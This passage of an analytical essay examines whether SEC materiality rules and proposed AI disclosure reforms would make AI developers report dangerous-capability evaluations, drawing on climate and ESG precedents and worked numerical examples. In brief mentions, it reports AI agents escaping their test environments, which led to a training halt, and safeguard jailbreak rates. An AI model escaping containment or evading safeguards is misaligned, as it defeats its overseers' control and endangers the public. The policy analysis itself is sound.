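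The matching was also generous because one general sentence about a type of risk counted as a match, even if it did not mention the product involved. The 50% figure for disclosed incidents is therefore probably an upper limit on how well filings cover these harms. Even when the researchers counted any disclosed AI harm as a match for any incident, 26% of incidents had no match.

The study can't show that any company broke the law. It covers companies' filings but not what each incident cost them, so an undisclosed incident may have been too small to matter to investors. That could explain why Amazon and Apple, two of the largest companies, had rarely disclosed the relevant risk already (Amazon for only 8 of its 150 incidents, Apple for 12 of 72). The sample also leaves out private companies, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The incident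 databases rely on news coverage, which overrepresents large, English-speaking companies.

The results also apply only indirectly to evaluations, because an incident is a reported harm, while an evaluation can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. If a company finds a dangerous capability and tells nobody, no incident database will record it, so researchers cannot use this method to check how often companies keep such findings from investors. Cases like Anthropic's hacking tests, where the evaluation itself affected other people's systems, come closest to an exception.

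### A proposal for AI disclosure rules

Some researchers think the SEC should use the investor test to require much more disclosure. In October 2025, Strauss and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, proposed extending the existing filing system to AI.

The researchers first examined 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI that companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned business deals and financial results, and very few concerned safety. A language model was able to classify 7,440 of the filings and rated 4,952 of those (about two-thirds) as positive news. Many companies used the optional "other events" item, which the researchers took as a sign that companies did not know where AI news belonged or when it was important enough to report. The largest technology companies made few of these filings, with 14 from Amazon and 10 from Microsoft.

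The proposal has three main disclosure reforms:

- The SEC would issue guidance explaining which AI events and risks are likely to be material. Examples include major outages, errors that require a company to compensate or help many customers, and significant changes to safety guardrails.
- Form 8-K would get a new item for AI incidents.
- Annual reports would get a section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests its systems, and which outside suppliers it depends on.

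The 8-K item is modeled on a 2023 cybersecurity rule that requires a company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, with a narrow exception for national security and public safety. Strauss and colleagues argue that the rule, together with enforcement, has made companies report incidents faster and in a more comparable form.

Their main argument for relying on materiality is that legislators, courts, investors and the public already understand it. They contrast it with "arbitrary technical thresholds" for AI models. This is an advantage because a developer writes its own safety thresholds and can change them, but it cannot redefine materiality. But a familiar legal term doesn't make unfamiliar facts easy to classify. Judges know how to assess whether a merger is important to investors, but none has yet had to make that judgment about an AI model's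 virology score.

The SEC first issued guidance on cyber risks in 2011. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that companies' cyber warnings became less associated with later breaches after the guidance, because companies began to warn about cyberattacks regardless of their exposure. AI guidance could easily produce similar boilerplate. An 8-K item is probably harder to fill with generic language, since the company has to describe something that happened.

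### Capabilities and business effects

The proposal deliberately leaves out what the researchers call "abstract capabilities". An AI incident would trigger an 8-K only if it meaningfully affected the company's operations, customers, compliance or financial results. Two of the researchers, Strauss and O'Reilly, were blunter in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025). They wrote that there are two competing stories about AI risk, one about a runaway superintelligence that causes a catastrophe and the other about a commercial technology driven by profit, and that only the commercial one belongs in corporate filings.

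Most dangerous-capability evaluations would therefore fall outside the new item. The trigger may even be narrower than materiality itself. Under *Basic*, a company has to consider events that may never happen, but this item would apply only once there had been an effect on the business. Here is how it would probably apply to the six findings at the invented company that sells only AI:

| Finding | Investor test | Proposed 8-K item |
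| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold crossed, launch delayed | Almost certainly material | Probably a report, because of the delay |
| Threshold crossed, launch on time | Probably immaterial | No report |
| Dangerous internal model | Probably immaterial | No report unless it disrupts the business |
| Capability not ruled out | Probably material | No report until there is a delay |
| Training halt | Probably material | Probably a report |
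| Leap in finding software flaws | Probably material | No report, because nothing has gone wrong |

The suggested guidance would cover a few more test results. Strauss and colleagues say a company should consider filing an 8-K when jailbreak rates change unusually, or when changes to guardrails are likely to affect harmful outputs or regulatory exposure. For example, if the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards rose from 2% to 10% after an update, the company's lawyers would have to consider whether the increase was material. A test of the same model without its safeguards would not raise that question in the same way, even if it revealed a new ability to help make a weapon.

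The proposal's omission of capabilities was easier to defend in October 2025 than it is now. Since then, the US government has forced two Anthropic models off the market over what one of them could do, and OpenAI has halted training because its agents escaped their test environments. Both events involved dangerous capabilities and affected business. The proposal would probably cover them, but only after the damage to the business had begun. Anthropic's prospectus a year later described both events, and nobody seems to have objected to the existential warnings in a corporate filing because they concerned capabilities.

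Excluding capabilities does have some advantages. Developers run many evaluations on every new model, and if each worrying score required an 8-K, investors would receive the avalanche of trivial information that the Supreme Court warned about in *TSC*. A developer facing such a rule might also run fewer tests. Someone who cares mainly about public safety could accept both points and conclude that capability findings should be reported somewhere other than the SEC.

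### The SEC's review of its rules

The SEC, by contrast, is moving toward requiring less disclosure. In January 2026, its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for public comments on reforming Regulation S-K, which contains Items 101, 105 and 303. More than 100 letters had arrived by July, when Atkins argued for requiring less in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*. These were his own views, and the full Commission had not adopted them.

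Atkins thinks years of new rules have made companies spend a great deal on lawyers, consultants and managers' time to produce long reports that investors ignore or struggle to understand. The number of US public companies has fallen by 40% over the past few decades, and he wants to make going public and staying public more attractive.

Atkins also defines materiality narrowly. He argues that information must at least help investors assess financial returns to count as material, because returns are the interest they share. He explicitly rejects "double materiality", which would also count a company's effects on other people. A biological-weapons finding could still be material on this view, but only through its likely effect on the company's value.

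One proposal under discussion, a "materiality overlay", would let companies omit any immaterial information that Regulation S-K asks for. It would have a limited effect on disclosure of dangerous-capability findings, because Items 105 and 303 already cover only material matters. The overlay would matter more if the SEC adopted the annual AI section that Strauss and colleagues want, because a company could then leave out most of that section by deciding that its AI testing was immaterial.

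Risk factors bother Atkins in particular. In a February speech (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*), Atkins recalled supporting the 2005 rule that extended them to annual reports. People at the SEC had expected two or three pages on what worries managers most. Instead, Atkins said, risk factors became "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". In 2020 the SEC began to require a summary from any company whose risk factors ran past 15 pages. Many companies kept the long version and added a summary. Anthropic's risk factors run 94 pages, more than six times that threshold.

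Atkins suggested that the SEC or companies could publish a shared list of risks that apply to almost every business, such as natural disasters and new regulations. Companies would refer to the list and describe only the risks specific to them. AI-assisted hacking might eventually belong on the list. A shared list could make a frontier developer's filing more useful, because removing the generic warnings would make the statements about its own models easier to find.

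Another suggestion carries more risk for investors in AI companies. To discourage companies from listing every conceivable danger, Atkins proposed protecting them from some fraud claims if they failed to disclose the effects of widely publicized events likely to affect most companies. Suppose AI-assisted hacking hit most large businesses, and one developer had known from its own tests that its model could make such attacks much easier. The developer might claim this protection by arguing that the attacks were a publicized event affecting everyone. The SEC would have to write the exemption so that it did not protect a company that knew more about the danger than everybody else.

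In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress set up to represent investors' views, recommended guidance that would have companies disclose more about AI. They would explain how they define AI, how their boards oversee it and, where material, how it affects their operations and customers. The committee did not ask for capability evaluations. Allmendinger and colleagues, citing remarks Atkins made to the committee that month, note that the SEC has declined to adopt AI-specific rules and relies on materiality instead.

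### More rules or fewer

Atkins and the Council's researchers share some views, although they reach different conclusions. Strauss and colleagues quote Atkins's view that disclosure should follow materiality, and use it to argue for AI rules. Both sides also complain about boilerplate, but they disagree about its cause. Atkins blames detailed requirements and fear of lawsuits, while the researchers think companies write platitudes because nobody has told them what is material about AI.

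The evidence on annual reports fits either explanation. Companies wrote vaguely about AI without any AI-specific rule, which suggests that detailed requirements are not the main problem. But the 2011 cyber guidance seems to have produced more generic warnings, so guidance may not be enough either. No AI-specific rule was in place when Anthropic stated that its models "have demonstrated" dangerous capabilities. That statement may owe more to the Ninth Circuit's decisions on Alphabet and Facebook, and to Anthropic's habit of talking about danger, than to anything the SEC has asked for.

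The SEC's proposal to let companies report every six months makes the dispute more pressing. If a company whose financial year ends in December learned in mid-September that its main model had a serious problem, quarterly reporting would require it to update its risk factors by mid-November. Under half-yearly reporting, it might not have to do so until its annual report early the following year. Strauss and colleagues argue that if quarterly reporting ends, stronger requirements to report events as they happen should replace it.

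They also disagree with Atkins about why large companies stay private. Atkins thinks the burden of disclosure deters them from going public, but the researchers blame the 2012 JOBS Act, which made it easier to raise large sums without registering with the SEC. Before the act, a company generally had to start public reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record. The limit is now 2,000, or 500 who do not meet the wealth, income or other tests for accredited investors. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count, and a fund that pools money from hundreds of people can count as one shareholder.

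Strauss and colleagues would count the people who invest through such funds and require companies to register once they had raised, for example, $1 billion privately or had 250 shareholders. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed, according to Mowshowitz, so a threshold like that would have required it to report long before October 2026. It would also apply now to OpenAI, which under current rules can keep its draft prospectus confidential as long as it doesn't sell shares to the public.

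## Arguments borrowed from environmental and social disclosure

If a developer finishes its safeguards in time for launch, the discovery that its model could help a novice make a pathogen is probably immaterial to investors. People who worry about carbon emissions, unsafe products, working conditions and other environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters have long faced the same difficulty, because a company can do a lot of damage without losing much money. Scholars and campaigners have made four main arguments that a reasonable investor would want to know about ESG matters anyway, and anyone who wants investors to see AI evaluations could use all four.

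A judge or a company's lawyers could accept such an argument when applying the existing rules, which would make a finding material without any new law. Or the SEC could base a new rule on the argument. It tried this for climate change, and the results suggest what an AI rule would face.

### How the SEC has handled environmental disclosure

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to consider the environment in their decisions. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, wanted the SEC to respond by making companies report their effects on the environment. The SEC adopted a much narrower rule, which required companies to disclose the material effects that complying with environmental laws would have on their spending, earnings and competitive position. In 1975 the agency explained that it generally could not require disclosure for the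 sole purpose of promoting "social goals" unrelated to the securities laws.

NRDC sued the SEC and eventually lost. In *NRDC v. SEC* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Congress had given the agency broad discretion over whether to require disclosures beyond those listed in the statutes. The court's reasoning left room for a later Commission to use that discretion differently, and the court did not hold that environmental information is immaterial.

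The SEC's 2010 guidance on climate change explained that existing disclosure requirements, such as risk factors and Item 303, could already apply to the subject, and it created no new ones. For example, a coal-burning electricity company might have to discuss a proposed emissions law if the law was likely to materially affect its income.

The SEC went much further in March 2024, when it adopted a climate rule by three votes to two. Larger companies would have to report their greenhouse gas emissions if these were material. Almost every listed company would have to describe how its board oversaw climate risks, whether or not those risks were material, and report certain losses from severe weather once they reached 1% of pre-tax income.

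The rule has never taken effect. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended it within a month. In March 2025 the SEC stopped defending the rule, and that September the appeals court paused the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the SEC told the court on May 7, 2026 that it would reconsider. The next day the challengers asked the court to resume the case and strike the rule down, but the database records that the court refused. On May 29 the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule. As of early December 2026, the rescission does not appear to be final.

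The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that the law requires any new disclosure to be comparable to the kinds Congress listed in the 1930s, which concern a company's business and finances. It also argues, on practical grounds, that existing rules already cover material climate risks and that rescission would save companies about $4.9 billion a year. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure* (2026) adds that disclosure rules should not have "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior".

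Commissioner Hester Peirce had made similar objections when she voted against the rule in 2024. She thought that companies already had to disclose material climate risks, and that the rule would "spam investors" with details about whatever topic the Commission currently favored. The other dissenter, Mark Uyeda, called the rule climate regulation under the Commission's seal.

Dewey (2026) notes in *SEC Climate Rescission* that the proposed rescission raises questions well beyond climate. An SEC rule requiring companies to disclose dangerous-capability results would face several of the same objections. It would single out one kind of risk on a politically contentious subject. The SEC also says it has no scientific expertise on climate risks, and it presumably has none on virology either.

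Two of the objections to the climate rule would be weaker against an AI rule. The climate rule covered nearly every listed company, including many with little exposure, whereas an AI rule could cover only the handful that train frontier models. The SEC accepts specialized disclosure for particular industries, such as oil and gas. The SEC also complained that companies would have to measure their emissions to find out whether they were material, at an estimated first-year cost of $151,000 for companies that had to report them. Frontier developers already run the evaluations, so they would mostly have to decide what to do with the results.

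### Harm that comes back to the company

The first argument is that a company which harms other people will eventually lose money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so investors should want to know about the harm early. *How ESG Issues Become Financially Material to Corporations and Their Investors* (Freiberg, Rogers and Serafeim, 2019) describes five stages in this process. At first, society tolerates the harm or doesn't know about it. Then a company behaves worse than its rivals, or new information changes what people will accept. Campaigners and the press react, companies try to win back trust, and finally regulation or a competitor's innovation forces the whole industry to change.

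The coal company Massey Energy went through all five. Inspectors cited it for more than 3,000 safety violations between 1995 and 2010, but the citations didn't make safety a serious financial problem for the company. In April 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Politicians and local communities condemned Massey, which blamed the explosion on a sudden surge of natural gas. Regulators issued $10.8 million in fines, the Justice Department reached a $209 million settlement, and another company bought Massey in 2011.

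On this argument, an AI evaluation is material only if outsiders are likely to learn about the danger or suffer from it, and somebody can then make the company pay. The cost must also be large enough, and come soon enough, to affect what the shares are worth today.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes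 in how it designs its models.

The FTC's action supports the argument in one important respect. It came within months and required no new AI law, because the FTC already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. By contrast, the opioid maker Purdue Pharma filed for bankruptcy in 2019, nineteen years after the first reports of people abusing its main drug.

A subpoena only demands evidence, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Freiberg and colleagues cite the $5 billion penalty that Facebook paid in 2019 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but the FTC could impose it because Facebook had allegedly broken an earlier agreement with the agency. A developer with no such agreement would probably face a smaller direct cost, although it might have to change its products.

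The FTC also asked about safety incidents, which have already happened. A worrying result seen only in the laboratory gives the agency much less reason to start an investigation. Once it is investigating, however, the agency can demand internal documents, and an unpublished result that contradicts the company's public claims could become evidence of deception. An immaterial finding could therefore become material months later without any change in the model.

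Critics of the first argument reply that the cost may never come, or may come too late for investors to care. Suppose the invented company, with its $40 billion of revenue, has a 10% chance of paying a $3 billion penalty. If the penalty were due next year, the expected cost would be $300 million, or 0.75% of revenue. If it were due in ten years and investors discounted future money at 10% a year, the expected cost today would be only about $116 million, or 0.3%, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

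Investors can even reward the harm for a while. The US Food and Drug Administration called teenage vaping an "epidemic" in September 2018, and the e-cigarette company JUUL received much of the blame. Yet its valuation rose from $16 billion that summer to $38 billion in December. A year later the tobacco group Altria wrote off $4.5 billion of its $12.8 billion investment in JUUL. The harm did eventually cost investors money, but in 2018 an observer could easily have concluded that they didn't care about it.

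Freiberg and colleagues concede that regulation is usually slow and reactive, and that carbon emissions would be more material if more governments charged for them. They also argue that materiality depends more on how serious people think a harm is than on how serious it really is. This creates a circular problem for unpublished findings. If a company keeps secret that its model is dangerous, the public can't be angry about it, so the financial risk is low and the company may have less reason to disclose the danger.

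The AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with filings fit the first argument fairly well. Companies almost never disclosed the risks behind harms spread across society, but they disclosed the risks behind somewhat under half of the incidents involving discrimination or a loss of privacy, where the people harmed can often complain or sue. Fraud was an exception, as companies failed to disclose the risk in 42% of cases. The researchers suggest this is partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

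They reply to the critics that public authorities can make companies bear the cost. If a government imposes large fines for creating a danger, the danger becomes a financial risk and companies have to consider disclosing it. This seems right, but regulators would first have to learn of the danger some other way. Disclosure under the investor test would then inform shareholders of regulators' existing concerns, but it would be a poor way to alert regulators to new dangers.

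### What large investors ask for

The second argument is that large professional investors presumably know what a reasonable investor would consider important. If they ask for information about climate change or AI safety, that seems like good evidence that the information is material.

Plenty of evidence shows that investors ask for environmental, social and governance (ESG) information. Freiberg and colleagues report that a set of principles committing investors to consider ESG matters has more than 2,300 signatories, which manage over $89 trillion. They also cite a survey in which most institutional investors said their main reason for using ESG data was that the issues are financially material or will become so. In 2017 ExxonMobil's shareholders voted, against management's wishes, for the company to report on how efforts to limit climate change could affect it.

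Investors have also objected to the SEC's retreat. Chemnick (2026), in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, reported in August that public pension fund managers had told the agency climate disclosures provide valuable information that isn't always available elsewhere. These funds must pay pensions for decades, so they have an ordinary financial reason to care about slow-moving risks.

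The main objection is that investors may want information for political reasons or because of their clients' values. Public officials are divided. West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* reported that a coalition of state financial officers supported the SEC's proposal to rescind its climate rule. Officials on both sides are responsible for public money, so it is hard to treat either side's opinion as the reasonable investor's.

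In a March 2026 speech that Atkins quotes, Peirce accepted that it is "not unreasonable to consider non-economic factors when investing". She argued that people count as investors because they care about economic returns, whatever else they care about, so the law should treat returns as their common interest. On this view, a pension fund's request is relevant if the fund thinks the information affects returns, but the number of funds making the request does not determine whether the information is material.

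The SEC adds that if investor demand were enough to justify a rule, it could require disclosure on almost any subject, "however contentious, esoteric, or parochial". It also thinks that investors who want more information should pay for it themselves or persuade companies to provide it voluntarily, because otherwise all shareholders pay for information that only some of them use. This cost objection is weaker for a developer that has already run and written up an evaluation, though it would still have to pay lawyers to check what it published.

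Supporters could reply that the SEC is too quick to separate what investors want from what affects returns. A fund may be unable to tell whether a risk is financially important until it sees the information. Given the result of a virology evaluation, for example, a fund would want to know whether the next launch might be delayed, which is hard to judge from a general warning.

Another reply is that information can be material if it would change how a reasonable shareholder votes, even if it would not change whether they buy the shares. After its 1975 hearings, the SEC concluded that interested investors would use social information more for voting than for deciding what to buy or sell, and it treated this as a reason for caution. But a year later, in *TSC*, the Supreme Court defined materiality in a case about a shareholder vote.

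That reply may soon matter less. SEJ's *SEC Move Would Hinder Shareholders Pushing Companies on Climate Action* (2026) reports that the SEC wants to scrap the rule that lets shareholders formally petition companies. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) explains that these proposals are not legally binding, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously. Atkins thinks a few people abuse the system. One individual was the sole or lead sponsor of about 41% of the proposals that shareholders voted on in the year to June 2026, and only 8% of those won a majority. If the rule goes, shareholders will have fewer votes in which to use safety information, and outsiders will lose one way of measuring how many shareholders want it.

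There is still little evidence that investors want the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee asked for more disclosure about AI but did not ask for these results. Private funding rounds could provide better evidence than surveys or open letters, because investors in them can bargain for the information they want. If venture funds regularly insisted on seeing the results before investing, and offered a lower price when they were bad, that would be strong evidence that a reasonable investor in a listed developer would care about them too.

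### Investors who own the whole market

Both of those arguments concern the company's own shares. The third is more ambitious, because it counts losses at other companies. The legal scholar Madison Condon set it out in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), and Jeffrey Gordon developed a related version in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Much of the stock market belongs to pension funds, index funds and other investors who hold shares in hundreds or thousands of companies.
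2. When one company damages the wider economy, these investors lose money on their other shares.
3. A typical reasonable investor would therefore want to know about the damage, even if the company that caused it never paid anything.

Suppose the invented AI company is worth $800 billion and the rest of the stock market is worth $60 trillion. An index fund owns 5% of both. Criminals use the company's model to disable payment systems for several weeks. The AI company loses 5% of its value and the rest of the market loses 1%, so the fund loses $2 billion on its shares in the AI company and $30 billion on its other shares. If an evaluation showed a 2% chance of such an attack, the fund's expected losses would be $40 million and $600 million respectively. An investor who looked only at the AI company would miss most of the fund's expected loss.

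Condon's version is about externalities, and climate change is her main example. She argues that a diversified investor could rationally press an oil company to cut its emissions at the expense of some of its profit, if the rest of the portfolio gained more. Gordon focuses on risks that affect the whole market, such as climate change and financial crises, because investors can't avoid them by diversifying. A catastrophic cyberattack or an engineered pandemic would fit his description.

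The strongest objection comes from the wording of the SEC's rules, which define material matters as those a reasonable investor would consider in deciding whether to buy "the security registered". The SEC accordingly describes the investor's interest as the return "from the disclosing company". On that reading, materiality covers the $2 billion loss but not the $30 billion loss.

Peirce's reasoning does not go quite as far. The index fund seeks economic returns, as she requires, and earns them from thousands of companies. Her critics could say that the SEC has to add the words about the disclosing company to exclude the other $30 billion, and that those words don't follow from the idea that investors want to make money.

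But the SEC's wording also fits how investors use information. If the fund sells its AI shares after reading about the evaluation, it avoids the $2 billion loss but still faces the $30 billion loss, because the model is just as dangerous whoever owns the company. The $30 billion loss is therefore mostly irrelevant to a decision to buy or sell this share.

The fund could use the information to vote against directors who planned to release the model without better safeguards. This is probably the argument's best chance of fitting within existing law, since *TSC* concerned voting. But it would apply only to what a company must say when it asks for votes, and only where shareholders have enough votes to affect the outcome. If a company's founders control most of the votes, outside shareholders could learn about the danger and still be unable to act on it.

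Even in a vote, some shareholders' interests differ from the fund's. An employee with most of her savings in the AI company's shares might prefer an early launch, while the fund prefers a delay. The investor test is based on a single reasonable investor and provides no obvious way to choose between the two.

The argument would also apply beyond AI safety. If losses at other companies count, a chemical company would have to consider how its pollution affects hotels, and a bank how its lending affects house builders. An AI developer's plan to cut prices could be material because it would hurt rivals held by the same index funds, and therefore diversified owners. Supporters of the argument for AI safety are unlikely to want companies to treat competition as a harm. A narrower rule could count only damage to the whole economy, as Gordon's focus suggests, but the SEC or Congress would have to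 write it, because the existing test contains no such limit.

### Catastrophes that are unlikely but enormous

The fourth argument relies directly on *Basic*'s probability-magnitude test, under which an unlikely event can be material if its effect on the company would be large enough. A catastrophe caused by the company's own model might lead to ruinous lawsuits, a ban on its products or the loss of its license to operate in important markets. Few events could have a larger effect, so on this argument even a small chance of such a catastrophe should be material.

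Shareholders' losses stop growing once a catastrophe is bad enough to destroy the company, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. In the invented company, that is $800 billion. A one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the shares is an expected loss of $800 million, or 0.1% of the company's value. An evaluation that doubles the estimated chance adds another 0.1%. To change the expected value of the shares by 5%, an evaluation would have to raise the estimated chance of ruin by five percentage points.

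The risk of an event that killed everyone would matter to shareholders, but it would give them little reason to prefer one company's shares to another's, because the event would destroy all their investments.

Critics worry that if remote catastrophes count as material, everything will. For example, an earthquake could destroy a chip factory, and a solar storm could disable power grids. Nearly every dangerous-capability evaluation concerns some route to disaster, so developers afraid of lawsuits could bury investors in the kind of trivial information that *TSC* warned about.

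The probability is also hard to estimate. In *Basic*, a court could judge how likely the merger was from board resolutions and instructions to bankers, but nobody has comparable evidence about engineered pandemics. If one expert puts the chance at one in a hundred and another at one in a million, the expected loss on $800 billion of shares is $8 billion by the first estimate and $800,000 by the second. A company could probably find a respectable expert to support whichever estimate it preferred.

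Supporters can answer the first worry better than the second. Everyone already knows that earthquakes happen, so a general warning adds almost nothing. A developer's discovery that its main product can plan an attack on a power grid is specific to that company, and investors can't learn of it anywhere else. Item 303 also only requires companies to discuss effects that are reasonably likely, which leaves out most remote catastrophes.

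The uncertainty about probability is harder to deal with, but companies sometimes have evidence that reduces it. Massey's shareholders could not have predicted the explosion of April 2010, but they could have learned from the 3,000 violations that the company's mines were more dangerous than the general risk of mine explosions would suggest. Repeated failures of an AI company's safeguards, or several escapes from its test environments, could provide similar evidence, while a single high score on a virology test would be much weaker evidence.

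After the explosion, Congress used a financial reform law passed that July to require mining companies to report certain safety violations and shutdown orders to the SEC, whether or not a reasonable investor would consider them important. Freiberg and colleagues report that deaths fell from an average of 0.16 per 1,000 mine workers in 2006–2010 to 0.09 in 2011–2018. Inspectors also became stricter over the same period, so disclosure may explain only part of the decline. Congress could impose a similar duty on listed AI developers, and the SEC would then not need any of the four arguments to justify it.

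## Harms that fall on the public and not on shareholders

If someone used a developer's model to start an epidemic, most of the people who fell ill would own no shares in the company. Economists call a cost that a company imposes on others an externality. Under the investor test, an externality counts only if some of the cost comes back to the company, and the amount that can come back is limited.

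### The public's loss and the shareholders' loss

Suppose an evaluation shows that releasing a model adds a chance *p* of a disaster that does *H* dollars of harm. The company would have to pay a fraction *s* of that harm, and its market value is *V*. The public's expected loss is *p* × *H*.

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose everything they paid for their shares, but victims generally can't pursue their houses or savings. Their expected loss is therefore at most

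*p* × (the smaller of *sH* and *V*).

Suppose the company's value *V* is $1 trillion, which is close to the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic in Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Suppose also that the harm *H* is $10 trillion and its probability *p* is 1 in 10,000. The public's expected loss is then $1 billion, while shareholders' expected loss is at most $100 million, or 0.01% of the company's value. If the company had to pay for only 1% of the harm, it would owe $100 billion, and shareholders' expected loss would be $10 million, or 0.001% of the company's value, which is 10 cents for someone who owns $10,000 of the shares.

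Shareholders' expected loss can never exceed *p* times the company's value. If the harm were $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the public's expected loss would rise to $10 billion, but shareholders' expected loss would still be at most $100 million.

Limited liability explains only part of the gap. If shareholders had to pay for the whole disaster, their expected loss would be $1 billion. That is still only 0.1% of *V*, and a company could reasonably call it immaterial. The investor test compares a loss with the size of the company, so a danger that would easily justify a regulator's attention can look trivial for a trillion-dollar business.

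Victims might also collect much less than *V*, because a company's market value mostly reflects expected future profits, and a disaster could wipe those out. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. Even if victims got all of that, it would cover 1.3% of a $10 trillion harm. In a bankruptcy, they could have to compete for it with the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power.

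### What the calculation leaves out

A company can lose money in a disaster without paying victims anything. Anthropic warned investors that a severe incident could damage customers' trust and bring regulatory costs as well as liability, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Suppose the losses other than liability come to $400 billion, on top of the $100 billion for victims. Shareholders' expected loss then rises from $10 million to $50 million, which is still only 0.005% of *V*.

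Smaller but more likely events add more to shareholders' expected losses. If the same evaluation also implied a 10% chance that the government would ban the model, costing shareholders $200 billion, their expected loss would rise by $20 billion, or 2% of *V*. The finding might well be material then, but almost entirely because of the risk of a ban.

A finding can also be material for reasons that have little to do with its expected cost, as the SEC's staff explained in 1999. If managers released a model knowing that it could help someone kill thousands of people, investors might reasonably want to know because of what the decision showed about their judgment as managers.

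The investor test may therefore cover some dangerous findings that it would seem to miss based on the arithmetic. But these other reasons don't become much stronger as the danger to the public grows. A ban would cost the company about the same whether it prevented a disaster that would have done $10 trillion of harm or $20 trillion. Diversified investors would lose more on their other shares in the larger disaster, but the SEC's wording appears to exclude those losses.

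### Harms nobody can sue over

For some harms, *s* is close to zero because no victim has a realistic claim. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives election interference and misinformation as examples. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

Weil also describes harms whose causes are too indirect for a lawsuit. For example, a developer might publish details of its model and training methods that help rivals catch up. The leading companies then rush and take less care, and one of their models hurts people. The victims could perhaps sue the company whose model hurt them, but not the developer that published the details.

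Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". It is hard to see who could sue over such harms. Allmendinger and colleagues say that filings rarely disclose them because they fall on everyone, so no single person can hold the company to account.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a business school dean, complained that Anthropic's prospectus describes harms only as possible costs to the company. He compared it with a register of 103 AI risks he had compiled with the charity Oxfam. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions people losing skills. A doctor who gradually loses skills by relying on an algorithm probably has no claim against the company that built it. Chakravorti thinks some of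 these harms could eventually affect shareholders, for example if customers find that checking the AI's work uses up much of the time it saves.

A lawsuit can also cost a company money even if nobody wins damages. If the nonprofits suing five developers in California won a court order restricting the developers' models, shareholders could lose heavily.

### Misuse by someone else

Many biological and cyber evaluations test what someone other than the developer could do with the model. If that person caused harm, they would usually be the obvious one to sue, but a terrorist or criminal gang is unlikely to be able to pay $10 trillion in damages.

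Victims may find it difficult to sue the developer, because negligence law requires them to show that it failed to take reasonable care. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that runs the standard evaluations and adds the standard safeguards is unlikely to be liable when someone jailbreaks its model and uses it for a massive internet scam. Weil thinks this is probably true even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

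His explanation is that courts judge how carefully someone did something, and rarely whether they should have done it at all. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court might similarly ask whether a developer tested its safeguards properly, but not whether it should have released such a capable model.

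A court could still treat a company more harshly if its own tests had revealed the danger. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A detailed system card could therefore help injured people, as well as investors, sue the company.

Contracts can also make a developer pay for other people's misuse. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. These promises raise *s*, but only for the losses they cover. Anthropic makes no such promise to someone injured in an attack who has never done business with it.

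### Harms that arrive after investors have sold

An investor who plans to sell next year may not care about a disaster in twenty years. In theory this shouldn't matter much, because whoever buys the shares will care, so the price should fall as soon as investors learn about a distant loss. Under the materiality test, the reasonable investor also includes people deciding whether to buy.

However, discounting widens the gap between the shareholders' loss and the public's. Suppose the disaster in the example would happen in twenty years and the company would pay 1% of the harm. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the shareholders' expected loss of $10 million is worth only about $1.5 million today. A government that discounted at 2% a year would value the public's expected loss of $1 billion at about $670 million. Discounting therefore raises the ratio of the public's loss to the shareholders'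 from 100 to about 450.

The company may also have closed by then, although stolen copies of its model could still be in use. If managers keep the finding secret, today's shareholders can sell at the full price and leave the buyers with the loss. The buyers might have no remedy, because investors generally cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 more than five years after a misleading statement.

### Extinction

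Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. So *p* need not be tiny, but even a large chance of extinction gives an investor no reason to trade.

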